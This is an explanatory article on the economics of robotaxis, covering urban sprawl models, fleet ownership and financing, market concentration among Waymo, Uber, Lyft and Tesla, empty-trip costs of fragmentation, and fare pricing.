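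High interest rates and construction costs had already stalled many projects in the city, so some of these homes might have gone unbuilt even without Waymo's rent. But depots and apartments do compete for land, because both do well close to the center. Eskenazi (2026) makes this point in *Are autonomous vehicles and San Francisco development on a collision course?* about sites like a lot at Fifth and Brannan streets, where Waymo cars were parked in September.

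Robotaxi fleets can take over existing garages without any building work. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Robotaxis Are Now Fighting Residents for Parking Spots* describes a San Francisco condominium garage where Waymo's cars now occupy floors on which theater visitors used to rent spaces by the hour. The robotaxis replaced other parked cars, so the land is still used for parking.

Changes like these affect particular blocks. Waymo has about 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region, probably too few to have changed rents across it, so the larger predictions about land come from economic models.

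### Why cheaper travel moves the city's edge

*Mathematical modeling of urban sprawl* (2026) summarizes the standard model, which economists developed in the 1960s. In this model, all jobs are in the center and every household has the same income. Nobody would accept a longer commute unless the land were cheaper, so rent falls with distance from the center. The city ends where households would pay no more for the land than a farmer would. The city spreads farther as commuting gets cheaper.

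Zakharenko adds parking and driverless cars to a model of this kind. His city is a half circle with a port at its center. Firms want to be near the port because they ship their goods through it, and land goes to whoever offers the highest rent. He chose the numbers to resemble a typical American city, with 1.92 million workers, jobs within about 10 kilometers of the port and homes up to 34 kilometers from it.

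At the average wage and speed, an American commuter's time costs about 77 cents a mile and running the car costs about 15 cents. Zakharenko assumes that not having to drive halves the cost of a passenger's time, which cuts the cost of the daily round trip from $1.14 to $0.66 for each kilometer between home and work.

Cheaper commuting changes what people will pay for land. Living 10 kilometers farther out used to add $11.40 a day in commuting costs, so the land had to be that much cheaper to attract anyone. Now it adds $6.62, which makes distant land more attractive relative to land closer in. Workers are also better off, and in the model they spend part of the gain on larger plots.

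Parking moves out of the center. Each job there takes up about 62 square meters, and each commuter's car takes up another 31, so land that held two jobs can hold three once cars drop people off and park elsewhere. Almost all the cars spend the day in a belt of parking just outside the job district, because driving there empty costs only 18 cents a day per kilometer.

Once driverless cars cost no more to own than ordinary ones, the model gives these changes:

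| | Change |
|---|---|
| Distance from center to edge | +3.5% |
| Land area of the city | +7.1% |
| Land used for parking | +7.4% |
| Average distance from home to work | +13.9% |
| Rent at the center | +34% |
| Rent 10 km out, at the old edge of the job district | −39% |
| Rent 16 km out, where commuters' homes used to begin | −42% |
| Rent at the old edge of the city | from zero to slightly above zero |

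Parking moves out of downtown, but the land it uses grows because more people commute and each commuter still has their own car, with one space by day and another by night. Traffic at the busiest point rises by 28%, not counting empty cars. The main model does not include congestion, and Zakharenko expects automation to increase road capacity enough to make up for the extra traffic. But estimates of that increase in the survey he relies on range from 7% to 200%.

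In the Dutch simulation *Spatial effects of automated driving* (2017), people who can use their time in the car move out of cities, and home prices fall in the cities and rise outside them. This is consistent with the rise in central rents in Zakharenko's model, where land for workplaces in the center gains value but the homes closest to the center lose value. When the Dutch researchers simulated faster, more comfortable self-driving public transport, it drew people into cities.

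### Shared fleets and private cars compared

Li and colleagues model a linear city of 2,000 households, with the center in the middle, where some households own driverless cars and others ride in shared ones. Private cars need a parking space at home and another at work. Shared cars need no parking inside the city, because they drive all day and spend the night outside it.

With nothing but ordinary cars, the city ends 25.6 kilometers from the center. If every household owns a driverless car, it ends at 27.1 kilometers, and if every household uses shared cars, at 20.9. The model's inputs show where the difference comes from. Each household accounts for a certain length of the line, in meters:

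| | Home | Workplace | Parking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 25.6 |
| Private driverless cars | 14.3 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 27.1 |
| Shared driverless cars | 13.1 | 7.8 | 0 | 20.9 |

With 1,000 households on each side of the center, the meters of home and parking per household equal the distance to the city's edge in kilometers. Easier travel adds 1.5 meters to the home of a household with its own driverless car. Sharing removes 5 meters of parking. It adds only 0.3 meters to the home because Li and colleagues assume that people find shared cars less comfortable and private.

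In the model, the city shrinks once more than 28.6% of households share vehicles, or 26.3% when congestion is included. Below these thresholds, larger homes take up more land than the reduction in parking frees.

Shared cars do need some land in the city, as Santa Monica shows, but assuming they need none has little effect on the result. If every four households needed one shared car, and each car had one depot space inside the city, the edge would move out by only about 0.6 kilometers. Comfort has a larger effect, but not one large enough to reverse the result. If shared cars were as pleasant as private ones and homes grew just as much, the city would still end about 22 kilometers from its center.

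In two models, the effect of driverless cars on sprawl depends on downtown congestion and parking demand. *Hypercongestion, autonomous vehicle, and urban spatial structure* (Dantsuji and Takayama, 2023) models a downtown so crowded that adding cars reduces the number that get through each hour. There, driverless cars may make commuting more expensive and reduce the suburban population, though the city still expands outward. If the city limits how many cars can enter downtown at once, driverless cars make commuting cheaper and the city becomes less dense. *Self-driving cars and the city* (Zhao and Larson, 2020) finds sprawl in some versions of its model and denser cities in others, depending on how far parking demand falls as commuting gets cheaper. In all versions, people are better off but use more energy.

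Robotaxis currently do little to encourage sprawl. Waymo's average ride in California is 4.25 miles, while the average American car commute in Zakharenko's data is 12 miles. The cars also serve only a limited area, and a rider who moves farther out pays for the extra distance on every trip. A private driverless car would not be confined to a service area, and its owner would pay only the running costs of the longer drive.

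Li and colleagues choose the proportion of households that share cars and calculate the effects, so their model can't predict whether that proportion would pass 28.6% in a real city. That depends on how many people would give up their own cars and rely on a fleet, including for the daily commute, when demand is highest.

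## Who owns the cars, and why one operator may come to dominate

When a household gives up its car and rides in fleet cars instead, someone else has to buy those cars and keep paying for them even when there are few riders. Companies pay these costs in today's fleets, but Tesla proposes that private owners pay them.

### Who pays when the cars stand idle

Suppose a robotaxi costs $100,000 and lasts five years. At 20 rides a day, it provides 36,500 rides, so each ride has to cover $2.74 of the purchase price. At 10 rides a day, each has to cover $5.48. A better model might also make the car obsolete in less than five years.

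Waymo carries both risks itself. It borrowed $5 billion, partly to expand its fleet, and has to repay the money however few rides it sells. In return, it keeps the whole fare wherever riders book through its own app, and it alone decides where the cars go. Uber, Lyft and fleet-management companies help with the daily work of running the cars, according to a November 2026 Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

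When a partner buys the cars, as Pony.ai's partners do, the partner loses the most if few people ride. The developer also loses its license fees if the partner takes the cars off the road. A developer can enter many cities this way with little capital, but it gives up part of the fare and some control over the service.

Uber built its business on drivers who bring their own cars, and it is now taking on some of the risk it used to leave to them. In August 2026 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said Uber expected to commit more than $10 billion to driverless cars over the coming years (Yildirim, 2026, *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*). At the time, riders could book robotaxis through Uber in 7 cities, and he expected as many as 15 by the end of the year.

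A bank or leasing company could also own the cars and rent them to an operator for a fixed monthly sum, so the operator would still lose money when demand was weak. The owner's main risk would be that the operator failed. A used robotaxi is worth little without working driving software, so the owner would then need the developer to keep supporting the cars or another operator to take them over.

### Buying a car to rent it out

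Tesla wants its customers to add their own cars to its robotaxi network when they are not using them. Elon Musk, its chief executive, described the idea in 2016, and it was still a plan in November 2026. That month Li and Zardini (2026) published *To Own or Not to Own?*, which models who would buy a car under such a scheme.

People in the model travel by car for an average of 58.6 minutes a day, though the time varies between people. Owning a car costs $31.72 a day, plus a premium for the self-driving equipment. Riders pay $18.75 per hour of riding, and the platform that runs the network keeps a quarter of it. The owner pays $6 for each hour the car drives for others, including the drive to the rider, and is left with a little under $8 per paid hour. With a premium of $10 a day, a car that its owner never uses covers its costs after about five and a half paid hours a day, or 16 trips of 20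 minutes. WeRide's robotaxis in China average 21 rides a day, so an owner could plausibly reach 16.

An owner who rents out a car may find it across town with a passenger when they need it. People who travel a lot mind this most, so the heaviest users in the model tend not to rent out their cars. The other owners rent out their cars for all of the idle time, because each additional hour brings the same expected gain.

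In one case, with 20 potential participants per square kilometer and all travel falling within 12 hours of the day, 34.4% of people own a car when there is no network. With a network, 24.0% of people give up a car and 12.4% buy one only to rent it out, so ownership falls to 22.9%. By the model's formulas, people who travel less than roughly 19 minutes a day buy cars as an investment, those who travel more than roughly 110 minutes keep one for themselves, and everyone in between rides in the investors' cars.

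Sharing can also raise the number of cars in dense markets with expensive cars if people travel at all hours, because investors then buy more cars than heavy users give up. If everyone travels within the same four hours, no network forms, because owners need their cars when riders want them.

The platform has little reason to aim for fewer cars. Li and Zardini searched for the fare and commission that brought it the most revenue. At those settings, car ownership was about the same as without a network if the self-driving equipment added nothing to a car's price, and about 6 percentage points higher if it added $30 a day. A city that limited how many hours a day each car could be rented out could increase ownership, because the limit would shrink the fleet that lets other people live without a car.

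Li and Zardini calibrated the model to American cost data. They assumed that people without a car have no useful alternative to the network, so the results fit a car-dependent suburb better than central San Francisco.

A network of private cars is also hard to start. In the model, a market with no sharing is always stable, because owners don't list cars when there are no riders and riders don't rely on the network when there are no cars. Wang, Lin and Li (2021), in *Aggregate Modeling and Equilibrium Analysis of the Crowdsourcing Market for Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly find that a small platform renting private cars may lose money. A company that owns its fleet can put cars on the street before it has riders and accept losses for a while. Tesla could also start with its own cars.

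### Whether households give up their cars

Robotaxis are too few to show up in car ownership statistics. Even if each of the roughly 1,200 in the San Francisco region had replaced ten household cars, they would have removed only 12,000 out of more than five million. The available evidence on car ownership therefore comes from older services.

Surveys suggest that people give up cars when they join car-sharing services, whose members rent cars by the hour and drive themselves. For *Impact of Carsharing on Household Vehicle Holdings* (2010), Elliot Martin, Susan Shaheen and Jeffrey Lidicker surveyed 6,281 North American households that belonged to such services. The average number of cars per household had fallen from 0.47 to 0.24 since they joined. But some households probably joined because they already planned to sell a car, and a survey of members cannot separate them from households that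 gave up a car because of the service.

Austin provided a reverse test when Uber and Lyft left in May 2016, after voters upheld the city's rules on driver background checks. Robert Hampshire and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 people who had used the services, and about 9% said they had bought a car because of the shutdown. These answers are self-reported, but they describe past purchases prompted by an outside event.

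Registration records, which do not depend on what people say, are less encouraging. Jacob Ward and colleagues compared American states and urban areas before and after Uber or Lyft arrived. Their 2019 study of states found that vehicle registrations per person fell by 3% on average. Their 2021 study of urban areas, *The Impact of Uber and Lyft on Vehicle Ownership, Fuel Economy, and Transit across U.S. Cities*, found a rise of 0.7%, with larger increases in areas that already had many cars.

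Some of that rise may come from people who bought cars to drive for the apps. A company-owned driverless fleet has no such drivers, so it might reduce household ownership more than ride-hailing did. Under Tesla's plan, investors would buy the cars instead of drivers. Robotaxis are also cheaper to run because they have no driver, and if fares fall far enough, households that kept a car while using Uber might give it up for Waymo. But the records don't show how low fares would have to be.

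### Why a larger fleet can serve riders faster

If free cars are scattered at random over an area with a grid of streets, the average drive to pick up a rider is about

0.63 × √(area ÷ number of free cars).

Under this formula, which Wang and colleagues use in their model, four times as many free cars in the same area cut the drive to a pickup in half. A larger fleet therefore has shorter waits and drives fewer empty miles per ride. This attracts more riders, whose fares pay for more cars.

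Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets and service areas, which Herger lists, show how thinly the cars are spread. The last column of this table assumes that a third of the cars are free at any moment:

| Region | Cars (at least) | Service area, square miles | Cars per square mile | Pick-up drive by the formula, miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| San Francisco | 1,200 | 330 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
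| Austin | 300 | 150 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Real pick-ups are longer. According to the monthly filings, Waymo's cars in California drive about a mile to reach each rider, perhaps because available cars bunch together in some places and are scarce in others. The distance has hardly changed since December 2023, when the fleet was a small fraction of its present size, because Waymo has expanded its territory along with its fleet.

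The square root also limits how much an established operator gains from being larger. Take two operators that share 100 square miles, one with four times as many free cars as the other, whose cars drive at 12 miles an hour:

| Free cars, larger and smaller fleet | Pick-up time, larger fleet | Pick-up time, smaller fleet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 5.0 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
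| 400 and 100 | 1.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 4,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 minutes | 1.0 minute | 0.5 minutes |

A denser fleet can offer much shorter waits when both fleets are small, but the difference shrinks as they grow, and few riders would choose an app to save half a minute. Density can therefore shut out a newcomer that starts with ten available cars, but it does little to stop one that can afford a thousand.

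### Costs that do not grow with the fleet

Developing driving software costs roughly the same whether it runs in a hundred cars or a hundred thousand. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on it, that comes to about $38 a ride at Waymo's half a million rides a week, and about $8 a ride at five times that number. Mapping a city and getting its permits are mostly one-time expenses.

One large fleet in a city can offer shorter pick-up times than several small ones, while software costs favor a few large developers worldwide. A developer with 500 cars in each of 20 cities spreads its software costs over as many cars as one with 10,000 in a single city. Licensing also spreads these costs, so Pony.ai can share them among partners who compete with each other.

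A developer whose cars drive more also records more rare events, such as a mattress falling off a truck, and can use them to train and test its software. This helps companies that already drive tens of millions of miles a quarter, though a competitor with fewer miles can partly compensate with simulation, which Baidu and others use.

Laws can add fixed costs too. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that Waymo favors high license fees for new robotaxi operators. A $5 million fee would come to 50 cents a ride for an operator with ten million rides a year, and $50 a ride for one with 100,000. Uber has lobbied for a different barrier in New Jersey, proposing that human drivers provide at least 85% of the trips on any platform offering robotaxis during a three-year pilot. Waymo's own service has no human drivers, so it could not meet that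 rule.

### The price of fragmentation

Splitting a city's riders among separate fleets can also create empty trips between zones. Suppose ten people travel from zone A to zone B in an hour, and ten travel from B to A. A single fleet needs no empty trips, since each car that arrives in B picks up someone going to A.

Suppose two companies share the same 20 riders. The first gets six trips from A to B and four from B to A, so two of its cars have to return to A empty. The second gets four trips from A to B and six from B to A, so it has to send two empty cars to B. Together they make four empty trips, two in each direction.

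This extra empty driving is the price of fragmentation. Séjourné and colleagues studied what happens to it as the number of riders grows. The answer depends on whether travel is balanced. In the following table each rider picks one of the two companies by tossing a coin, and the last two columns are averages:

| Trips from A to B | Trips from B to A | Empty trips, one fleet | Empty trips, two fleets | Extra per 100 rides |
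|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 35.7 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 40.0 | about 0.01 |
| 1,200 | 800 | 400 | 400.0 | 0 |

When travel between A and B is balanced, chance nearly always leaves one company with too many cars in A and the other with too many in B. These imbalances grow with the square root of demand, so the extra driving they cause keeps growing in total but shrinks per ride.

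When more people travel one way than the other, both companies need to send empty cars in the same direction. With 1,200 trips out and 800 back, each company expects about 600 out and 400 back, so it returns about 200 cars empty. Together they return about 400, the same as a single fleet would. Splitting the market adds empty trips only if one company gets more trips back than out, and the chance of that shrinks toward zero as demand grows.

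Séjourné and colleagues prove that a whole city behaves in one of these two ways if each company's share of riders is the same everywhere. Which one depends on the best repositioning plan for a single fleet. If the empty trips in that plan link all the zones together, the price of fragmentation vanishes as demand grows. The three-zone city described earlier, where downtown and the airport both send spare cars to the suburb, meets this condition.

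The price keeps growing if the plan splits into separate clusters, with riders but no empty cars traveling between them. One example is San Francisco and Berkeley, which are connected by a long bridge and have roughly equal numbers of people traveling in each direction.

They also applied the test to New York taxi records from May and June 2016. On one day, the hours from noon to 1 p.m. and from 1 to 2 p.m. had nearly the same price of fragmentation at the actual number of trips, but as trips increased, it would vanish in one hour and keep rising in the other. Dividing the city into smaller zones made hours with a rising price of fragmentation more common.

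Splitting riders between companies causes much more empty driving when the companies have different shares in different places. Suppose the first company always wins 60% of the riders leaving A and 40% of those leaving B, perhaps because its depot is in A. With 1,000 trips each way, it has 600 from A and 400 from B, while its rival has 400 and 600. Each company must then drive 200 empty trips to return its cars to where they are needed. Together that is 20 empty trips per 100 rides, and the rate stays the same however large the market becomes. In the New York data, uneven shares made the price of fragmentation 10 to 100 times higher at large scale.

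The extra empty driving caused by splitting riders evenly between companies is therefore a weak argument for a single operator in a large city. Two or three more empty trips per hundred rides add little to the nearly four miles per ride that Waymo already drives without passengers. The calculation leaves out the drive to each pick-up, where the smaller fleet has a separate disadvantage, and it assumes that the companies do not change their fares to win particular trips.

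Human drivers reduce empty trips by working for several apps. A driver who drops off a Lyft passenger in B can take an Uber passenger back to A. Séjourné and colleagues suggest that cities could require driverless services to keep a significant number of such drivers. Another suggestion is an independent booking service, perhaps run by the city, that distributes riders so that each company's trips balance in each direction. In the example, each company would get five trips each way, and there would be no empty trips.

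### Why rivals can survive

Riders can install two apps for free and compare prices and waiting times before each trip. Uber and Lyft have shared the American market this way for more than a decade, although Uber is roughly three times as large. But Lyft can draw on some of the same cars as Uber because many of its drivers work for both companies, and a small driverless fleet would lack that advantage.

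Ride-hailing companies in China and Southeast Asia spent heavily to win riders and then merged. Didi took over Uber's Chinese business in 2016, and Grab took over Uber's Southeast Asian business in 2018. Both deals left one dominant app, even though riders could switch between apps.

A booking app that combines fleets makes it easier for a new operator to start. An operator with ten robotaxis and only its own app would keep riders waiting too long. On Uber, it can take the trips near its cars while human drivers serve everyone else. Riders get a car quickly, and the operator can add cars as it grows, but it depends on Uber's terms.

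Money is less of an obstacle for the largest competitors than for an ordinary start-up. Uber's planned $10 billion is twice what Waymo recently borrowed, and Amazon, Tesla and Baidu can also pay for thousands of cars. A city is therefore more likely to end up with a few rich operators than with dozens of small ones.

### Market shares so far

No American self-driving operator dominates ride-hailing in a large city yet. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, reports estimates by the analytics firm YipitData of Waymo's share of gross bookings, the total value of rides booked through apps. In June 2026 the share was 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. The highest shares in recent months were 16%, 17% and 19%. These are outside estimates, and Waymo's service areas kept changing, so small monthly changes mean little.

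Waymo's share of ride-hailing spending is slightly higher in Phoenix than in Los Angeles, even though Los Angeles has about five times as many Waymo cars per square mile. Time in service may matter more than fleet density, since Waymo has been open to the public in Phoenix since 2020, longer than anywhere else. Three cities are too few to separate the two effects. After six years, Phoenix riders still spend more than four fifths of their ride-hailing money with other companies.

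Waymo's present share probably depends more on the number of its cars than on how many riders would choose it. Its expansion plan could give the San Francisco region about five times as many Waymo cars as today. Assuming each car gave as many rides as now at the same fares, Waymo's share would rise from 15% to 75% if every additional ride came from Uber or Lyft, or to about 47% if every additional ride were a trip that people would not otherwise have booked. This expansion alone could give Waymo a leading position, though its share would probably be below 75% and could be below 47%, since it is also opening new cities and might run out of riders willing to pay its fares.

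YipitData's reported shares cover neither Austin nor Wuhan. Waymo has more than 300 cars in Austin, which could provide around 7,000 rides a day if they matched the rate of its California cars. Riders book all of these rides through Uber, so they would count as Uber's if measured by app and Waymo's if measured by fleet. Tesla has offered its own robotaxi rides in Austin since 2025.

Baidu's Apollo Go had a little over 400 cars in Wuhan in mid-2024, around 1% of the city's tens of thousands of taxis and ride-hailing cars. Its fleet has probably grown since then. Its share of cars understates its share of rides, because a robotaxi can work longer than a driver's shift.

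### The deals between Waymo, Uber and Lyft

Waymo used Uber to enter cities where it had few cars, and it is now leaving Uber's platform. In Phoenix, riders could book Waymo's cars through either company's app until the arrangement ended in May 2026. In July, Kenney (2026) confirmed in *Uber And Waymo Broke Up In This Major US City* that Waymo's cars were no longer available on Uber there.

In Austin and Atlanta, Uber has been the only way to book a Waymo. That exclusivity will end in January 2028, when Waymo plans to launch its own app in both cities. Its cars will stay on Uber until the contract expires in May 2028. The change also frees Uber to offer other companies' robotaxis in the two cities (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). The deal has therefore kept Waymo from building its own customer base there and kept rival fleets off the app that most riders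 already use. Uber's shares fell by more than 4% on the news.

Divided control of the fleet had also caused problems for the two companies themselves. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Waymo criticized how Uber routed and cleaned the cars, while Uber complained that it had too little say over where they went. In May 2026 a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta, reportedly because of Uber's routing.

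Waymo's arrangement with Lyft is looser. In 2025 the companies announced that Lyft's fleet subsidiary, Flexdrive, would look after Waymo's cars in Nashville. Riders would book through Waymo's app at first, and Lyft would be able to offer the cars later. Lyft earns money from maintaining the cars even if it never controls the bookings, and Waymo keeps its direct link to riders.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave a reason for wanting that link in an interview quoted by Slashdot. She called booking through Uber "a little bit of a crapshoot" because a rider could not be sure of getting a Waymo. If many riders care which company's car arrives, an app that combines several fleets is less appealing to them, and the operator with the most cars gains from having its own app. But Uber can replace Waymo's cars in Austin with another fleet's, and few customers will follow Waymo to a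 new app, if most riders only want the nearest or cheapest car.

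## Prices, access and passenger data

An operator that dominated a city through denser fleets and lower software costs could set its fares, choose which neighborhoods get cars, and keep a record of where much of the population travels. No operator has that position yet. Waymo takes about 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco, and riders who dislike its prices can use Uber.

### What a monopoly would charge

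Suppose people in a district take 100 − 5p rides an hour when the fare is p dollars, and each ride costs the operator $6. If several operators undercut one another, the fare falls to about $6 and people take 70 rides an hour. A monopolist maximizes its hourly profit, (p − 6) × (100 − 5p), by charging $13. People then take 35 rides an hour and the operator earns $245. Riders are $367.50 an hour worse off than they would be at a $6 fare. They pay $245 more for the 35 rides they still take, and they lose 35 other rides that would have been worth $122.50 more to them than the $6 fares.

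The monopoly fare depends on what other transport people can use. In this example, each extra dollar reduces demand by five rides. If households had sold their cars and each extra dollar reduced demand by only half as much, giving a demand of 100 − 2.5p rides, the monopoly fare would be $23. An operator can therefore charge more once its riders have given up their alternatives. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) argues that robotaxis, human-driven ride-hailing and private cars will probably all persist, because their costs differ and they suit different trips. If so, even an operator with no robotaxi rival would have limited room to raise fares.

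Traffic complicates the comparison. Suppose each ride also causes $4 of delay to other people on the road. The right fare is then $10, which covers both the operator's cost and the delay:

| | Fare | Rides | Riders' gain | Operator's profit | Delay to others | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $6 | 70 | $490 | $0 | $280 | $210 |
| Right fare | $10 | 50 | $250 | $200 | $200 | $250 |
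| Monopoly | $13 | 35 | $122.50 | $245 | $140 | $227.50 |

Under competition, people take 20 rides that are worth less than their full cost. The monopolist's fare prevents those rides, along with 15 others that are worth more than their full cost. With these numbers, the overall outcome is slightly better under monopoly, as it is whenever a ride causes more than $3.50 of delay. But riders gain only a quarter as much as they would under competition.

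### When an unregulated monopoly costs least

Satsukawa and Takayama (2025), in *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles*, study a version of this problem in which the operator has large fixed costs. A fixed number of commuters travel downtown on one road with a narrow point where a queue forms. They all want to arrive at the same moment, and each chooses when to leave and whether to take a private car or a robotaxi. Robotaxi passengers mind time in the car less because they can do something else, and robotaxis can follow one another more closely, so each uses less of the road's capacity. Social cost is the total money, time and inconvenience that commuters bear, minus the operator's profit.

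Take 1,000 commuters whose trips cost $22 each when everyone drives, $10 of it from queueing and arriving early or late. Robotaxi passengers mind time in the car half as much as drivers do. At a fare that covers only running costs, a robotaxi costs $1 more than a private car before any queueing, and the operator also has $350 of fixed costs. The model's formulas then give:

| Fare | Robotaxi commuters | Cost per commuter, no capacity gain | Social cost, no capacity gain | Cost per commuter, robotaxis use half the road | Social cost, robotaxis use half the road |
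|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | 800 | $22.00 | $22,350 | $18.00 | $18,350 |
| Average cost (50 cents more) | 700 | $22.00 | $22,000 | $18.50 | $18,500 |
| Monopoly ($2 more) | 400 | $22.00 | $21,550 | $20.00 | $19,550 |

If robotaxis take up as much road as other cars, each commuter's trip costs $22 in total, whatever the fare. People switch to robotaxis until the two ways of traveling cost the same, and their switching does not shorten the trip for those who still drive. Only the operator's profit changes with the fare, so the most profitable fare also has the lowest social cost, but the whole gain goes to the operator. If robotaxis take up half as much road as other cars, each commuter who switches lowers the cost of the trip for everyone, and the monopoly fare becomes the worst of the three fares.

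Satsukawa and Takayama find that a monopoly can have the lowest social cost only if there are enough commuters and the capacity gain is less than half the comfort gain. With the comfort gain used here, the second condition means that robotaxis would have to use more than three quarters as much road as ordinary cars.

Several assumptions favor the monopoly. The number of commuters is fixed, so a high fare never stops anyone from traveling. There is no transit or rival operator, and the wait for a pick-up is always the same. The cars never drive empty, although Satsukawa and Takayama note that empty driving could make a robotaxi use more road than a private car. Waymo's cars in California drive 40% to 50% of their distance empty, though in the morning many of those miles would be against the direction of rush-hour traffic. If each robotaxi in the example used 20% more road than a private car,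 the best fare under the formulas for a service already in operation would be $3 above running cost, which is more than even the monopolist charges.

### One fleet or two

With two operators, the fare depends on how they compete. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued in the 1880s that two sellers of the same thing undercut each other until the price reaches cost, which is $6 in the first example. Augustin Cournot had earlier assumed that each seller decides how much to supply and the price then adjusts. On Cournot's assumption, each operator in the example would supply about 23 rides and the fare would be $10.67. That is two thirds of the way from $6 to $13 and, by coincidence, close to the right fare when rides cause delay.

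Robotaxi markets have features of both models. Riders can compare two apps in seconds, which pushes prices toward Bertrand's prediction. But an operator has to order its cars long in advance and can't sell more rides than those cars can provide, which pushes prices toward Cournot's, especially on a busy evening.

A second fleet also raises costs, because it splits the free cars and lengthens pick-ups. In Cournot's version the fare is (20 + 2c) / 3, where c is the cost of a ride, so the cost would have to rise from $6 to $9.50 before riders paid as much as under a monopoly. In a large, evenly split market, fragmentation adds two or three empty trips per hundred rides, which raises the cost by far less than that. In a small city with a few dozen cars, longer pick-ups might raise it enough.

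Two robotaxi operators, which set fares with software by default, may also learn not to undercut each other. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs competing in a simulated market settled on prices well above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate. There is some evidence from real markets too. A study of German gas stations found that where two stations competed, margins rose by more than a quarter if both adopted pricing software and did not change if only one did.

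### What riders pay now

The most useful fare comparisons come from Obi, an app that shows prices from several ride services side by side. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports its second study, which covered nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay from late November 2025 to January 1, 2026. The table sets those averages beside the ones from its first study, in spring 2025:

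| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Tesla | – | $8.17 |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell from 31% to 13% between the two studies. About a quarter of that change came from Waymo cutting its prices, and the rest came from Uber raising its fares. The second study ran through the holidays, when fares may be higher than usual. The figures also exclude tips, and riders don't tip robotaxis. With a 13% tip, an average Uber ride costs as much as a Waymo ride.

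Waymo charges more than its rivals despite its small market share, so its higher prices are more likely due to a shortage of cars than to monopoly power. Riders also like the product, and Axios reports that people in Obi's survey were willing to pay extra for the novelty. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) says that a Zoox ride could also cost more than an Uber.

Tesla's fares rarely passed $10, according to Obi (2026), and at $1.99 per kilometer it charged less than half as much as the other companies. But its Bay Area cars had human drivers, who are Tesla employees according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, so the company was almost certainly losing money on each ride. It had only about 156 cars there, and riders waited 15 minutes on average.

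A fleet operator can easily change all its fares, and Tesla has already begun to end its introductory prices in Austin. It charged $1 plus $1 a mile until March 7, 2026, when it raised the base fare to $3.25. Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026) links the increase to high demand and waits of 10 to 15 minutes for a fleet of about 89 cars. By March 11 the price was $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Pricing Changes in Austin*. The price of a five-mile trip went from $6 to $10 in less than a week, in a city where Tesla competes with Waymo, Uber and Lyft.

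It is less clear whether robotaxis have made other rides cheaper. Gridwise makes an app that drivers use to track their earnings. Its *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* puts the median Uber fare nationwide at $18.01 in spring 2026, up 10.3% in a year, and the median Lyft fare at $14.99, up 7.1%. In San Francisco, it puts the median fare at $16.95, the same as two years before, while the companies' share of the fare fell from 19.0% to 10.2%. This is what one would expect if Waymo were forcing Uber and Lyft to hold prices down. But in Los Angeles, where Waymo has more cars per square mile and about the same market share, the companies' share of the fare fell by only 3.3%. Obi's averages also show Uber's San Francisco fares rising during 2025, though Obi collects price quotes and Gridwise records completed trips, which may explain part of the disagreement.

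### Fares that vary by place, time and person

Some fare differences reflect cost. As in the three-zone city, some rides save the dispatcher an empty trip and others create one, so charging less for the rides that save a trip and more for those that create one would reduce empty driving. An operator could also charge more where people have no other way to travel, and someone who sees only the fares would struggle to tell which reason explains a higher price. This question has come up in Chicago, where researchers found that Uber and Lyft fares were higher for trips tied to lower-income and nonwhite neighborhoods. Lyft rejected the study because it relied on neighborhood demographics.

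Time of day affects fares more for robotaxis than for ride-hailing. SlashGear's *Here's How Much A Waymo Ride Will Cost You*, which draws on Obi's first study, reports that Waymo's average premium of $5 to $6 rose to almost $9.50 at peak times. Higher fares on a busy night bring out more Uber drivers, but Waymo can add only a few cars by briefly delaying their charging, so its higher fares mostly affect which riders get a car. Tesla did not raise its fares at busy times in Obi's data, and its riders queued instead.

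Fares can also differ between people who want the same trip. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes tests in March and April 2026 in which 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft prices on the same routes at almost the same time. On 30 routes in 17 states, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. For an 18-mile Lyft trip across Kansas City, 55 volunteers saw 29 different prices, from under $31 to around $65. In Atlanta, 37 people who checked a five-mile Lyft ride within the same minute saw prices from $2.28 to $14.99 after discounts. About one in eight advertised discounts appeared to be fake, because the "reduced" fare was the same one other people saw without a discount.

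Uber and Lyft deny using personal data to set base fares. They say they personalize only promotions, and that prices change from second to second with the supply of drivers. Consumer Reports did not control for driver supply, so its test can't rule out this explanation. But changes in supply would not easily explain why people checking in the same minute saw two or three distinct prices, each shared by many of them.

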